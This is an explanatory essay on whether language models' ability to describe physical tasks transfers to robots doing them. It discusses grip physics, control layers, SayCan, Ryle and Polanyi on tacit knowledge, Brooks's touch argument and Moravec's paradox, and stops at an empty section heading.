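# Does knowing how to describe a physical task transfer to doing it?

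## What describing a task and doing it each involve

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained mainly to predict text, can produce instructions for most everyday physical tasks. The instructions for putting a pen in a desk holder would be something like "pick up the pen, hold it upright over the holder, lower it in and let go." This is verbal procedural knowledge, or know-how that people can put into words. Robotics researchers have been trying to use it in robots with arms and grippers since at least 2022. How far it helps such a robot do the task is partly an engineering question and partly an old question in philosophy.

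The three steps are correct and are enough for a person, but a robot needs much more information. It needs a grasp pose, which specifies where along the barrel the fingers close and from what angle. A pen lying flat on the desk has to turn ninety degrees before it fits the holder, and some grasps make that turn impossible. The robot also has to time the release, since a pen released too early topples off the rim.

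It also needs a grip force, which depends on the pen's weight and its friction with the skin. The words "pick up the pen" don't specify any of these values. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* gives the largest load a fingertip can hold as the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of static friction between skin and object. A ten-gram pen weighs about 0.1 newton. If two fingertips share that weight and the coefficient is 0.5, each must press with at least 0.1 newton. If the pen is greasy and the coefficient drops to 0.25, each must press with at least 0.2 newton.

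People handle this without noticing. They grip a little harder than the minimum needed, though estimates of the margin differ. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* puts it at 10 to 20% above the minimum, while *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* gives 20 to 50% of the force in use, or 25 to 100% above the minimum. If the pen still starts to slip, the fingers tighten about 74 milliseconds later, before the person is aware of it, according to a survey by Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. The signal to tighten comes from the skin. People with numbed fingertips press too hard and still drop things, even when they can see the hand. Most learned robot systems rely on cameras and lack this signal, although some newer robot hands have touch sensors.

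The commands for a movement contain much more detail than a description of it. As a rough estimate, suppose the whole movement takes ten seconds and the robot receives 50 commands a second. Each command has seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it is open. The movement therefore requires 10 × 50 × 7 = 3,500 numbers, compared with three short steps in words.

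The count overstates how much a controller has to work out. Successive commands in a smooth movement are nearly equal, so software can compress them heavily or fill in the path between a few chosen points. Physical surfaces can also guide the movement. In Zhang and Deng's example, a person moves a rod along a curved slot by pushing firmly along the slot and letting the hand yield sideways, so that the walls steer the rod. The inside of a pen holder can guide a pen in the same way. The number of real decisions is therefore probably far below 3,500. But some of the remaining decisions, such as how hard to grip and when to yield, depend on what happens at the moment of contact, which a description written beforehand can't contain.

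### The layers of robot control

Engineers usually split the robot's work into layers that run at different speeds. The rates here are typical values, mostly from Zhang and Deng. The rate for choosing steps is what the pen task seems to require.

| Layer | What it produces for the pen | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The locations of the pen and the holder, from camera images | 10–60 times a second |
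| Choosing steps | "Pick up the pen", then "hold it over the holder" | Once every few seconds |
| Setting gripper targets | The next position, rotation and opening of the gripper | 5–50 times a second |
| Moving joints | The torque at each motor | Up to 1,000 times a second |

The robot maker Figure uses separate networks for language and movement in its humanoid. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow network that interprets scenes and language ("System 2"), a faster one that sets joint targets 200 times a second ("System 1"), and a third that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second ("System 0"). The robot's fingertips detect forces as small as three grams, about a third of the weight of a pen.

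The lowest layer explains much of why contact is difficult. Nearly all learned systems command positions, and force is only a by-product. A joint controller compares the joint's position with its target and applies a torque that grows with the error. This works well in free air. But if the target is five millimetres too far left and the pen lands on the rim of the holder, the controller cannot distinguish the rim from any other resistance, so it pushes harder until something gives way or a safety limit trips.

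Robots also take in new images less often than they move. A large network takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to run, so it commonly predicts a batch of movements from one set of images, and the robot executes part or all of the batch before starting on the next. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how robot models cope with changes in hardware, reports that with one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, the arm gets a new command every 50 milliseconds but the network runs only once every eight commands. That leaves 400 milliseconds between one set of images and the next, about five times as long as a human hand takes to react to a slip.

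### Where a language model fits in

A robot policy is any system that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. *EDITH* (2026), a paper on robots that follow a person's gaze, writes it as π(a | o, ℓ): given an observation o and an instruction ℓ in words, the policy produces an action a. One way to bring in a language model is to split this in two:

π(a | o, ℓ) = π_l(a | o, g) × π_h(g | o, ℓ)

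Here the high-level part, π_h, chooses a smaller step g, such as "pick up the pen", and the low-level part, π_l, turns g into movement. A language model that chooses g is called an LLM planner. What it has learned about pens can affect the gripper's movement only through g.

SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, used a language model to plan tasks and other software to carry them out. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, and had enough general knowledge to rule out a placemat as a substitute, as Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A skill library is a set of ready-made movements, such as "pick" or "open drawer", that a planner can call. Besides skill names, a planner can pass down programs, sentences and geometric targets, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

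Another approach is to train the language model itself to move the robot. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images as well as text and answers in text. In 2023 Google researchers further trained a VLM on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. They called the result, RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three commands a second. Slowness is the usual difficulty with this approach. Figure's *Helix* describes robot policies as faster than VLMs but less general.

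The newest arrangement is direct control, in which a general model sets the robot's motion targets without a separate learned policy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do this. It takes in camera images and issues end-effector commands that give the position and rotation the gripper should reach. Ordinary software then computes the joint angles. The software around the model, which researchers call its harness, supplies images, tools and memory and passes the commands to the robot.

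Direct control is slow. Williams reports that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. Direct control also changes how designers handle timing. When a general model runs on top of a trained policy, they can fix in advance how often each layer runs. *RoboMATCH* (2026) argues that a general model working alone needs a variable schedule, in which the length of each movement depends on the stage of the task. For the pen, that would presumably mean one long move through free air and several short ones near the rim.

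### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another instruction about how to apply the maxims would not help, because he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing truths about it. The pen task has the same problem, since adding "grip gently" to the three steps does not specify how gently to grip.

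In the best-known reply, *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, knowing how to swim means knowing, about a particular way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates an obvious problem with this view, using the example of a non-swimmer whose instructor points at someone in the pool and truthfully tells her, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She now knows this fact but still can't swim.

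Defenders answer that she must know it under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in a form that can guide her own movements. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this does not solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute. That version applies naturally to robots. "Pick up the pen" would be practical knowledge only for a robot with a working "pick" skill in its library.

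Both sides of the dispute accept that someone can recite correct instructions and still fail, so a robotics model that describes the pen task perfectly and then drops the pen would not count against either view. They disagree about how to classify what is missing, and Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, argues that even this contrast is less clear than people assume. Observations of AI systems do not settle the dispute. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that knowing-that and knowing-how are systematically disconnected in artificial agents, but grants that this leaves Ryle's question unresolved.

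Ryle's regress shows that knowing a list of truths is not enough to apply them, but it does not rule out that a network trained on such lists could also learn to apply them. Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are easy for people but hard for machines, does not rule this out either, because it describes a record that new systems can change. Whether training on text, images and code supplies this ability, and for which tasks, is therefore a question for experiment.

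### Three questions inside "transfer"

People who ask whether verbal knowledge transfers to physical skill may mean any of three questions, and each needs a different experiment.

- Does the knowledge help a robot choose steps? To find out, researchers can keep the skill library the same, change the planner, and see whether the robot finishes more tasks.
- Does it make later robot training work better? Here the natural test is to train two policies on the same robot data, one starting from a vision-language model and the other from scratch.
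- Does it let a model move a robot without such training? For this, researchers connect a general model to an arm and count the tasks it completes.

Knowing how to describe a task can help a robot do it without being enough on its own. SayCan's language model was useful for choosing steps, though no language model at the time could move an arm, and generating the movements turned out to be the bigger bottleneck for many real tasks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) could gain a great deal from its language training and still be unable to do physical tasks without robot demonstrations.

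Whether a model can move a robot without robot training depends partly on what counts as training. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model studied demonstrations of each task, where a benchmark supplied them, and wrote itself notes and code before the test began. Its weights never changed, so in one sense it had no robot training for the task, although it had seen the task done where there were demonstrations. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a benchmark for humanoid robots, this preparation raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. The lower figure better reflects the ability the model already had, though it doesn't separate what the model learned from text from what it learned elsewhere.

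### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. A robot that picks up a pen, carries it to the holder and drops it beside the rim fails by this measure. Some benchmarks also give partial credit for each completed stage. The same attempt might then score half or more, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

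*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra on 20 tabletop tasks with three runs each. The model succeeded in 58.3% of runs (35 of 60) when it set only the end pose of each motion and a controller filled in the path, and in 40.0% (24 of 60) when it had to write all eight frames of the motion itself. The difference is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 46 to 70% and 29 to 53%, which overlap. The true uncertainty is larger because three runs of one task are likely to resemble each other.

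Success rates also depend heavily on the conditions of the test. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, Qin and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra's score as 22.48%, while *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives 81.9%. For the higher score, the model had studied demonstrations and could take up to ten times the standard number of steps. The extra steps seem to account for most of the gap, since success roughly tripled between the standard limit and the extended one. The lower score is closer to what the model does on a first, short attempt, and the higher one to what it can do with examples and enough steps to notice its mistakes and try again.

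That extra room is much easier to give in a simulator, where a step limit counts movements, not seconds, so a model can think for a long time before each move without penalty. The same researchers found that on real robots, safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time prevent a model from easily raising its success rate by taking more steps. A pen that rolls off the desk, for example, may be permanently out of reach. Simulators also only approximate friction and contact, which matter most in tasks like this one. And a policy that learned its position targets with one set of motors can do badly with another unless its training allowed for the difference.

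Tests on physical robots avoid the errors of simulation but usually have far fewer trials, because someone has to put the objects back after each one. With so few trials, luck can greatly affect the results. A robot that succeeds on half of its attempts has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

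## The view that physical skill lies outside what words carry

The most sceptical view of transfer is that words cannot convey the most important part of a physical skill, so a model that learns mainly from text cannot learn it. The argument for this view is spread across work by roboticists, a philosopher and a sociologist of science, as well as studies of a patient with amnesia. Most of this work predates language models.

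### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known observation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. The usual illustration is a chess robot, for which picking up a piece is harder than choosing a move that beats a grandmaster.

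His explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain are the product of about a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has refined seeing and walking so much that people don't notice the effort they take. Reasoning feels hard because people are still bad at it. So how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

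Moravec later gave figures for this in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). Conscious reasoning handles a few bits of data at a time, while the eyes and ears take in megabytes every second. The retina has about a million effective pixels and checks each one for an edge about ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 calculations per check, so the retina does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second. Assuming that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size, he estimated 100 trillion calculations a second for the whole brain, or about a million personal computers of the time.

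He was less pessimistic than people who cite him often are. He expected computers to reach that power in about thirty years, and robots to improve along with them. Single AI chips already exceed 100 trillion calculations a second, so by his estimate, a lack of computing power is probably not what holds robots back now.

The connection to words comes from Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert set out to make a robot that could build with children's blocks. It had a television camera and a mechanical hand with touch sensors in the fingertips. Their group needed several years and hundreds of small programs to get it working. Many everyday problems turned out to be more complicated than the puzzles adults find hard, and Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do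 best."

If he was right, instructions will tend to leave out the skills people perform best, because people write down what they notice. A model trained on those instructions would have the same gaps, no matter how many instructions were in its training data.

But one of Minsky's examples weakens this inference. His group found that a robot building a tower must avoid taking blocks from that tower to make it higher. People follow this rule without thinking about it, but once Minsky had noticed it, he could state it in a sentence. People may fail to mention something simply because it never occurred to them that anyone would need to be told.

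### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a stronger claim in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a friend's face from a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the problem "Polanyi's paradox" and argued that many jobs had resisted automation because programmers can't write rules for a task if nobody can say what the rules are.

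When people can't explain how they do something, it is hard to write rules for it by hand, but machine learning mostly gets around this problem. Neural networks learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs without being given rules for it. Language models learned grammar from text in much the same way, though most native speakers can't state its rules either.

A model can learn tacit knowledge from text if using that knowledge leaves a trace there. Grammar leaves one because every well-formed sentence is an example of its use, but a sentence about picking up a pen only describes the action. The sceptical view therefore needs a narrower claim than Polanyi's, namely that the physical part of a skill leaves too little trace in writing for a model to recover it.

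### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) gives some of the best evidence of how much written accounts leave out. Collins studied physicists trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was small, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

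In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The successful groups had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

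Part of the missing information was how precisely the electrodes had to be shaped. One laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one group found this impossibly difficult. Meanwhile, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

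This is strong evidence that published accounts can be inadequate, since the readers were trained physicists with equipment and the chance to practise. But the accounts fell short for several reasons. Some scientists deliberately withheld information. One said that an article contains enough to prove you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Others couldn't have passed on what mattered because they didn't know it themselves. For example, one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought was insignificant.

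Most of these gaps could have been filled by a sentence, such as "rough electrodes will do" or "check the transformer." A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the people who wrote it. Collins accepted that someone might yet build the laser from publications, and that he had chosen a field unusually well suited to his argument. The study therefore shows that the written record was incomplete, but not that it had to be. Little of the missing knowledge in his examples was about how to move one's hands. Reading everything published may not show a language model which details matter, and it may have to learn this by trying.

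Collins, a leading theorist of tacit knowledge, later came to see social knowledge, rather than bodily skill, as the main barrier for machines. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins thinks that people differ from machines because they share in collective tacit knowledge. This knowledge belongs to a society, and people use it when they act on their reading of a social situation. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, use a separate term, somatic tacit knowledge, for the bodily kind that scientists need to build and handle equipment.

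### The patient who learned without remembering

The amnesic patient H.M. seems to offer more direct evidence that skill and factual knowledge are separate. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to control his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, describes how the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a five-pointed star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. He learned to do this over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he had no memory of having done the task.

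Neuroscientists later distinguished declarative memory, which holds facts and events that people can report, from procedural memory, which holds skills built through practice. If the brain keeps the two separate, it seems natural to conclude that learning facts will never produce a skill.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013) reject that conclusion in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. Jason Stanley is one of the two philosophers who argued against Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the task. In a later experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, amnesic patients practised with unfamiliar tools. Their movements improved from day to day, but only because someone explained the tools again each day.

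Stanley and Krakauer therefore divide a skill into knowledge of what to do and what they call motor acuity, the gain in precision and smoothness that comes with practice. On this reading, H.M. kept the acuity, but someone had to give him the knowledge again at each session.

It is also unclear how H.M. learned the task at all, since he presumably had little besides unconscious motor learning to rely on. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that this kind of learning hinders healthy people in mirror-reversed tasks, even after a few days of training.

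H.M. improved his movements without retaining the facts, whereas researchers want to know whether a language model, which has the facts, can acquire the movements. An artificial network also need not store the two separately just because a brain does. H.M.'s case still gives the sceptical view modest support, because even on Stanley and Krakauer's account, which gives knowledge a large role, the instructions told patients what to do and their precision came from practice.

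### Brooks's argument from touch

Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) makes the strongest recent case for this view. Brooks worked with robots at Stanford in the 1970s, helped develop Moravec's paradox in the 1980s, and later founded Rethink Robotics. His argument here is about data, not evolution.

Brooks begins with the three great successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language. He argues that none of them used raw data, although people often describe them as "end-to-end" learning, in which a network takes in raw data and works out everything else. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. These methods grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out which parts of the signal a listener needs. Image networks have a structure modelled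 on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language to readers who are somewhere else.

In all three cases, people could already record the signal, store it and replay it to someone else who could make sense of it. No such technology exists for touch. Brooks thinks it is "probably dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity before anyone can measure and replay what a hand feels.

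The argument also requires that dexterity depend on touch. As evidence, Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb and the same task takes her about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, then fumbles to turn it the right way round, although she can see what she is doing and still feels forces through her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

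Brooks criticizes companies that train humanoid robots on video of people at work, including Figure and Tesla. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. If video leaves out what the hand feels, written instructions leave out even more.

A simple calculation supports him. When two fingers hold a pen from opposite sides, their pushes are equal and opposite, so they cancel and don't affect how the pen moves. A pen held with 0.2 newtons from each finger follows the same path as one held with 2 newtons. Even a perfect record of the pen's motion would not reveal how hard the person was squeezing. The only visible clue would be how far the skin or the object deforms, which is very little with a hard object like a pen.

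Readers of the essay raised several objections. One mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out the right object. Another reader argued that losing touch after learning to rely on it is different from learning without it, and that a robot could use other sensors instead. The first point seems right about the match videos, and the woman did eventually light the match. Brooks claims that ordinary cameras alone will not be enough, and he does not object to other sensors.

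A harder objection is that sceptics once said much the same about language. They argued that a machine could not master words without experience of the things the words refer to, and Brooks admits that the success of language models astonished him. But language models were trained on text, which is also what they had to produce, whereas video of hands shows their motions but not the forces they apply. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect robots to learn motions from video than forces.

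Even so, a robot doesn't have to recover the forces a person used. It can find workable ones by trial and error, or avoid needing precise ones. A simple two-fingered gripper can pick up many sturdy objects by squeezing harder than it needs to. Brooks's argument is strong against copying human dexterity from video, but weaker against a robot that does the job another way. Figure has since put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips, which suggests its engineers also found cameras insufficient for some tasks.

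### Is the paradox true?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether the two are inversely related. Researchers who say the paradox holds have looked only at tasks they find interesting.

Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind. They concentrate on tasks that are easy for people but hard for computers, because those make good tests of progress, and on tasks that are hard for people but easy for computers, because those are useful.

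Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Whether a task is easy or hard for people, the chance that it is easy for a machine is one half. If we leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task fits the paradox, even though the tasks themselves have not changed.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. When Moravec called reasoning easy for computers, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a world with a few fixed rules. Such programs failed in messier settings, where reasoning needs common sense. Reasoning may also depend on abilities that evolved earlier, rather than being a separate, simpler skill that a machine could acquire alone. Narayanan wrote that open-ended reasoning was still largely unsolved, but models have improved a great deal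 at it since, which weakens that part of his case.

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. People cited it as a typical case of Moravec's paradox until 2012 or 2013, when deep learning brought a sudden jump in object recognition. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but needed faster chips. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that progress there must be slow.

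A defender could reply that Moravec's original sentence compared two particular groups of skills and was true in 1988, however many other tasks it left out. The selection problem would then affect only the general law that people later made of it. Read this narrowly, though, the observation loses most of its use as a forecast.

Another possible reply is that the view did make predictions. In 1997 Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. The order has partly held up, since computers mastered chess long before hand-eye coordination. But chatbots now manage much social interaction, at least in writing, while robots still struggle to use their hands.

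Moravec also predicted in *Ripples and Puddles* that reasoning programs would not achieve comprehensive verbal common sense, "let alone sensory understanding," in the coming decades. Language models now have much of that verbal common sense. He could fairly object that they learn from examples, whereas he meant rule-based programs. Still, he expected humanlike intelligence to come mainly through robots that perceive and move, with reasoning added last, and language models did not develop that way.

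The evolutionary age of a skill thus seems to be a poor predictor of how hard it is for machines. The supply of recorded examples is a better one, since it explains their success at vision and language as well as chess, where programs can generate their own games. This supports Brooks's version of the sceptical view over Moravec's. It also makes the barrier seem less permanent, because someone may learn to record touch, or robots may gather enough experience of their own.

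### What the view predicts

If Brooks is right, robots should fail mostly at tasks that depend on force and touch, however well their models handle language. Tasks that a camera can follow should become possible earlier. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson on why towels and T-shirts suit current methods. The hand only has to open and close, the camera can see whether the grasp is good, and errors of one to three centimetres do no harm. Holson has also listed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do but that he expects to be much harder for humanoid robots. They include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

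Failures in such tasks would not be enough to confirm the view, because slow control and stiff, position-controlled arms also hurt performance most in these tasks. A robot might fail at them even if its model's estimate of how hard to press were exactly right. A better test is to keep the arm, the sensors and the control speed the same and change only the language model. If the view is right, a better model will help a lot with sorting and stacking and very little with plugs and matches. If a model with only cameras and no touch data learned to insert plugs as reliably as it stacks blocks, the view would be wrong about plugs, and its defenders would have to explain why matches are different.

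## The view that language models plan and other systems move

Since 2022, many roboticists who accept that words leave out much of a physical skill have used an LLM to plan the steps of a task and a separate system to move the robot. On this view, knowing how to describe a task transfers only to choosing the steps. It follows that engineers should focus on building a library of skills that work nearly every time.

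### Plans that read well but did not run

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested whether GPT-3 had already learned enough about housework to direct a character in a simulated home. The simulator, VirtualHome, has 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open". The team gave GPT-3 one worked example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and had it write the steps. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete each of 88 tasks.

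The judges accepted 78% of GPT-3's plans, compared with 70% of plans written by people. This comparison favours GPT-3, because the people had to use the simulator's restricted vocabulary and GPT-3 could write freely. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans would run in the simulator. Some used words the simulator did not recognise, as in "microwave the chocolate milk." A plan also failed if it skipped a step people take for granted, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

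To address this, the team translated each step GPT-3 wrote into one the simulator allowed. A second language model compared the step with all 47,522 allowed steps and substituted the one closest in meaning. GPT-3 then continued from the substituted step, so the rest of its plan followed from something the character could do. With translation, 73% of plans ran, but the judges accepted only 66% of them, partly because the simulator had no action close to what some plans needed.

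Whether a plan runs is a weak test of its quality. Smaller models wrote plans that ran more often than GPT-3's untranslated ones, mostly because the smaller models copied the example plan, which was for a different task. The experiment also involved no physical skill. "Grab cup" was a single action, and Huang and colleagues assumed that some controller could perform it. GPT-3 never saw the room, so it could not have known whether there was a cup.

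### How SayCan chose a step

Google's SayCan planned for a real robot and took account of what was in front of it. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave each skill a short label, such as "pick up the sponge", and scored every skill before each step:

score = p(label | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state, label)

The first factor comes from the language model. SayCan computes how probable the model finds each skill label as the next line of the plan, instead of letting the model write freely. The plan therefore can never include "use a vacuum cleaner" if the robot has no such skill.

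The second factor comes from a value function, a network that estimates how likely a skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, so the expected reward equals the chance of success. If a grasp works seven times in ten from some position, its value there is 0.7.

Multiplying the two gives the chance that a skill is the right one and will succeed, assuming that a failed skill makes no progress. The robot performs the skill with the highest score, adds its label to the plan and scores all the skills again, until "done" scores highest.

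Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is across the room from the sponge. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Done | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

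The language model rates "pick up the sponge" highest, but the combined score is too low because no sponge is within reach, so the robot goes to find one. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.80 and the value function 0.85, for a combined score of 0.68, the highest of the options.

The real scores were rougher than this. The value functions did not produce true probabilities, so the team rescaled them by hand. For picking, any value below 0.2 counted as 0 and any value above 0.5 counted as 1. Placing always got 1, and "done" always got 0.1. The language model's factor depended on how a skill was worded as well as how useful it was, so a label with "a" where "an" belonged could distort it.

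Only the language model's factor draws on verbal knowledge. The value functions came from practice, largely in simulation. The picking skills came mainly from 68,000 demonstrations, which people gave by steering ten robots remotely over 11 months. For placing objects and moving around the kitchen, the team used conventional motion planning and told the robot in advance where things were.

The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where they had also trained the skills, and in a real office kitchen. Three people rated whether each plan was right and whether the robot completed the task.

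| Test (2022) | Plan was right | Robot completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, 101 instructions | 81% | 60% |
| The 15 longest instructions, in either kitchen | 73% | 47% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 instructions | 100% | 33% |

If the robot completed tasks only when its plan was correct, it carried out about 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. Moving to a new room barely affected its planning but made its movement a good deal worse.

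Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of the skills the system's main bottleneck. Their overall figures don't fully support this, since bad plans lowered the success rate in the mock kitchen by 16 percentage points and bad execution lowered it by only another 10. But they had chosen skills that already worked well, and had left drawers out of the main test because the robot could not open them consistently. When they added drawers, every plan was right, but the robot finished only one task in three.

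They also kept the skills the same and changed the language model. The robot completed 74% of tasks with PaLM and 61% with the smaller model FLAN. When they removed the planner and gave the whole instruction to the robot policy, the robot completed none. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. On the 11 instructions that tested whether the system understood the robot's current situation, that share fell from 64% to 18%.

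Language models are much better now than when PaLM was released, so a current one would presumably avoid most of SayCan's planning mistakes. But the robot would not open the drawer any more often if it used the same drawer-opening skill.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has twenty steps and one failure ruins it, a robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps has about a 36% chance of finishing (0.95²⁰). To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of its steps.

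Letting the robot retry each failed step once cuts a 5% failure rate per step to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

| Success per attempt | Twenty steps, no retries | Twenty steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

A second attempt can thus raise a skill's success rate from 90% to 99%, an improvement that might otherwise take years of work. This strongly supports the division of labour, since a language model could plausibly be good at noticing a failure and deciding what to do about it.

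However, the last column is optimistic because it assumes that the system detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, the 95% robot finishes 79% of its tasks. The column also assumes that the failed step can be repeated. If half of all failures do permanent damage, such as breaking a glass, the robot finishes 59% of its tasks, even if it detects every failure. Finally, the column assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a gripper that slipped because the object was too smooth will probably slip again.

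SayCan had no good way to detect failures, so it scored each step as if the last one had worked, unless its value functions picked up the failure. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added text reports to the planner's prompt, such as whether the last action had succeeded. They tested this on simulated blocks and bowls, with random errors added to the robot's observations and actions.

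The planner put all the blocks in matching bowls in 56% of trials when it knew only which objects were present. This rose to 70% with reports of success or failure, and to 82% with a running description of which parts of the goal were complete. The model and the pick-and-place skill were the same throughout, so the gain came from better information.

Stacking all the blocks was much harder. The same changes raised success from 4% to 10% and then 26%. The robot can retry a block that misses its bowl, but a block that hits a tower may knock down those already stacked. The reports in this test came from scripted modules in the simulator, whereas a real robot has to judge its own progress from camera images.

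Models still make mistakes in that judgement. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), a vision-language model chooses a humanoid's next movement from a fixed pool every half second. As its record of past steps grew longer, the model sometimes concluded that it had reached an object that was still far away. The system therefore has a separate checker that can overrule the model's choices. The survey *Physical AI* points out that a skill retrieved from a library can match the task even when the conditions for using it don't hold, so a bigger library does not by itself make a robot more capable. The planner also needs to know when each skill applies and how to tell that it has finished.

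### HomeBody

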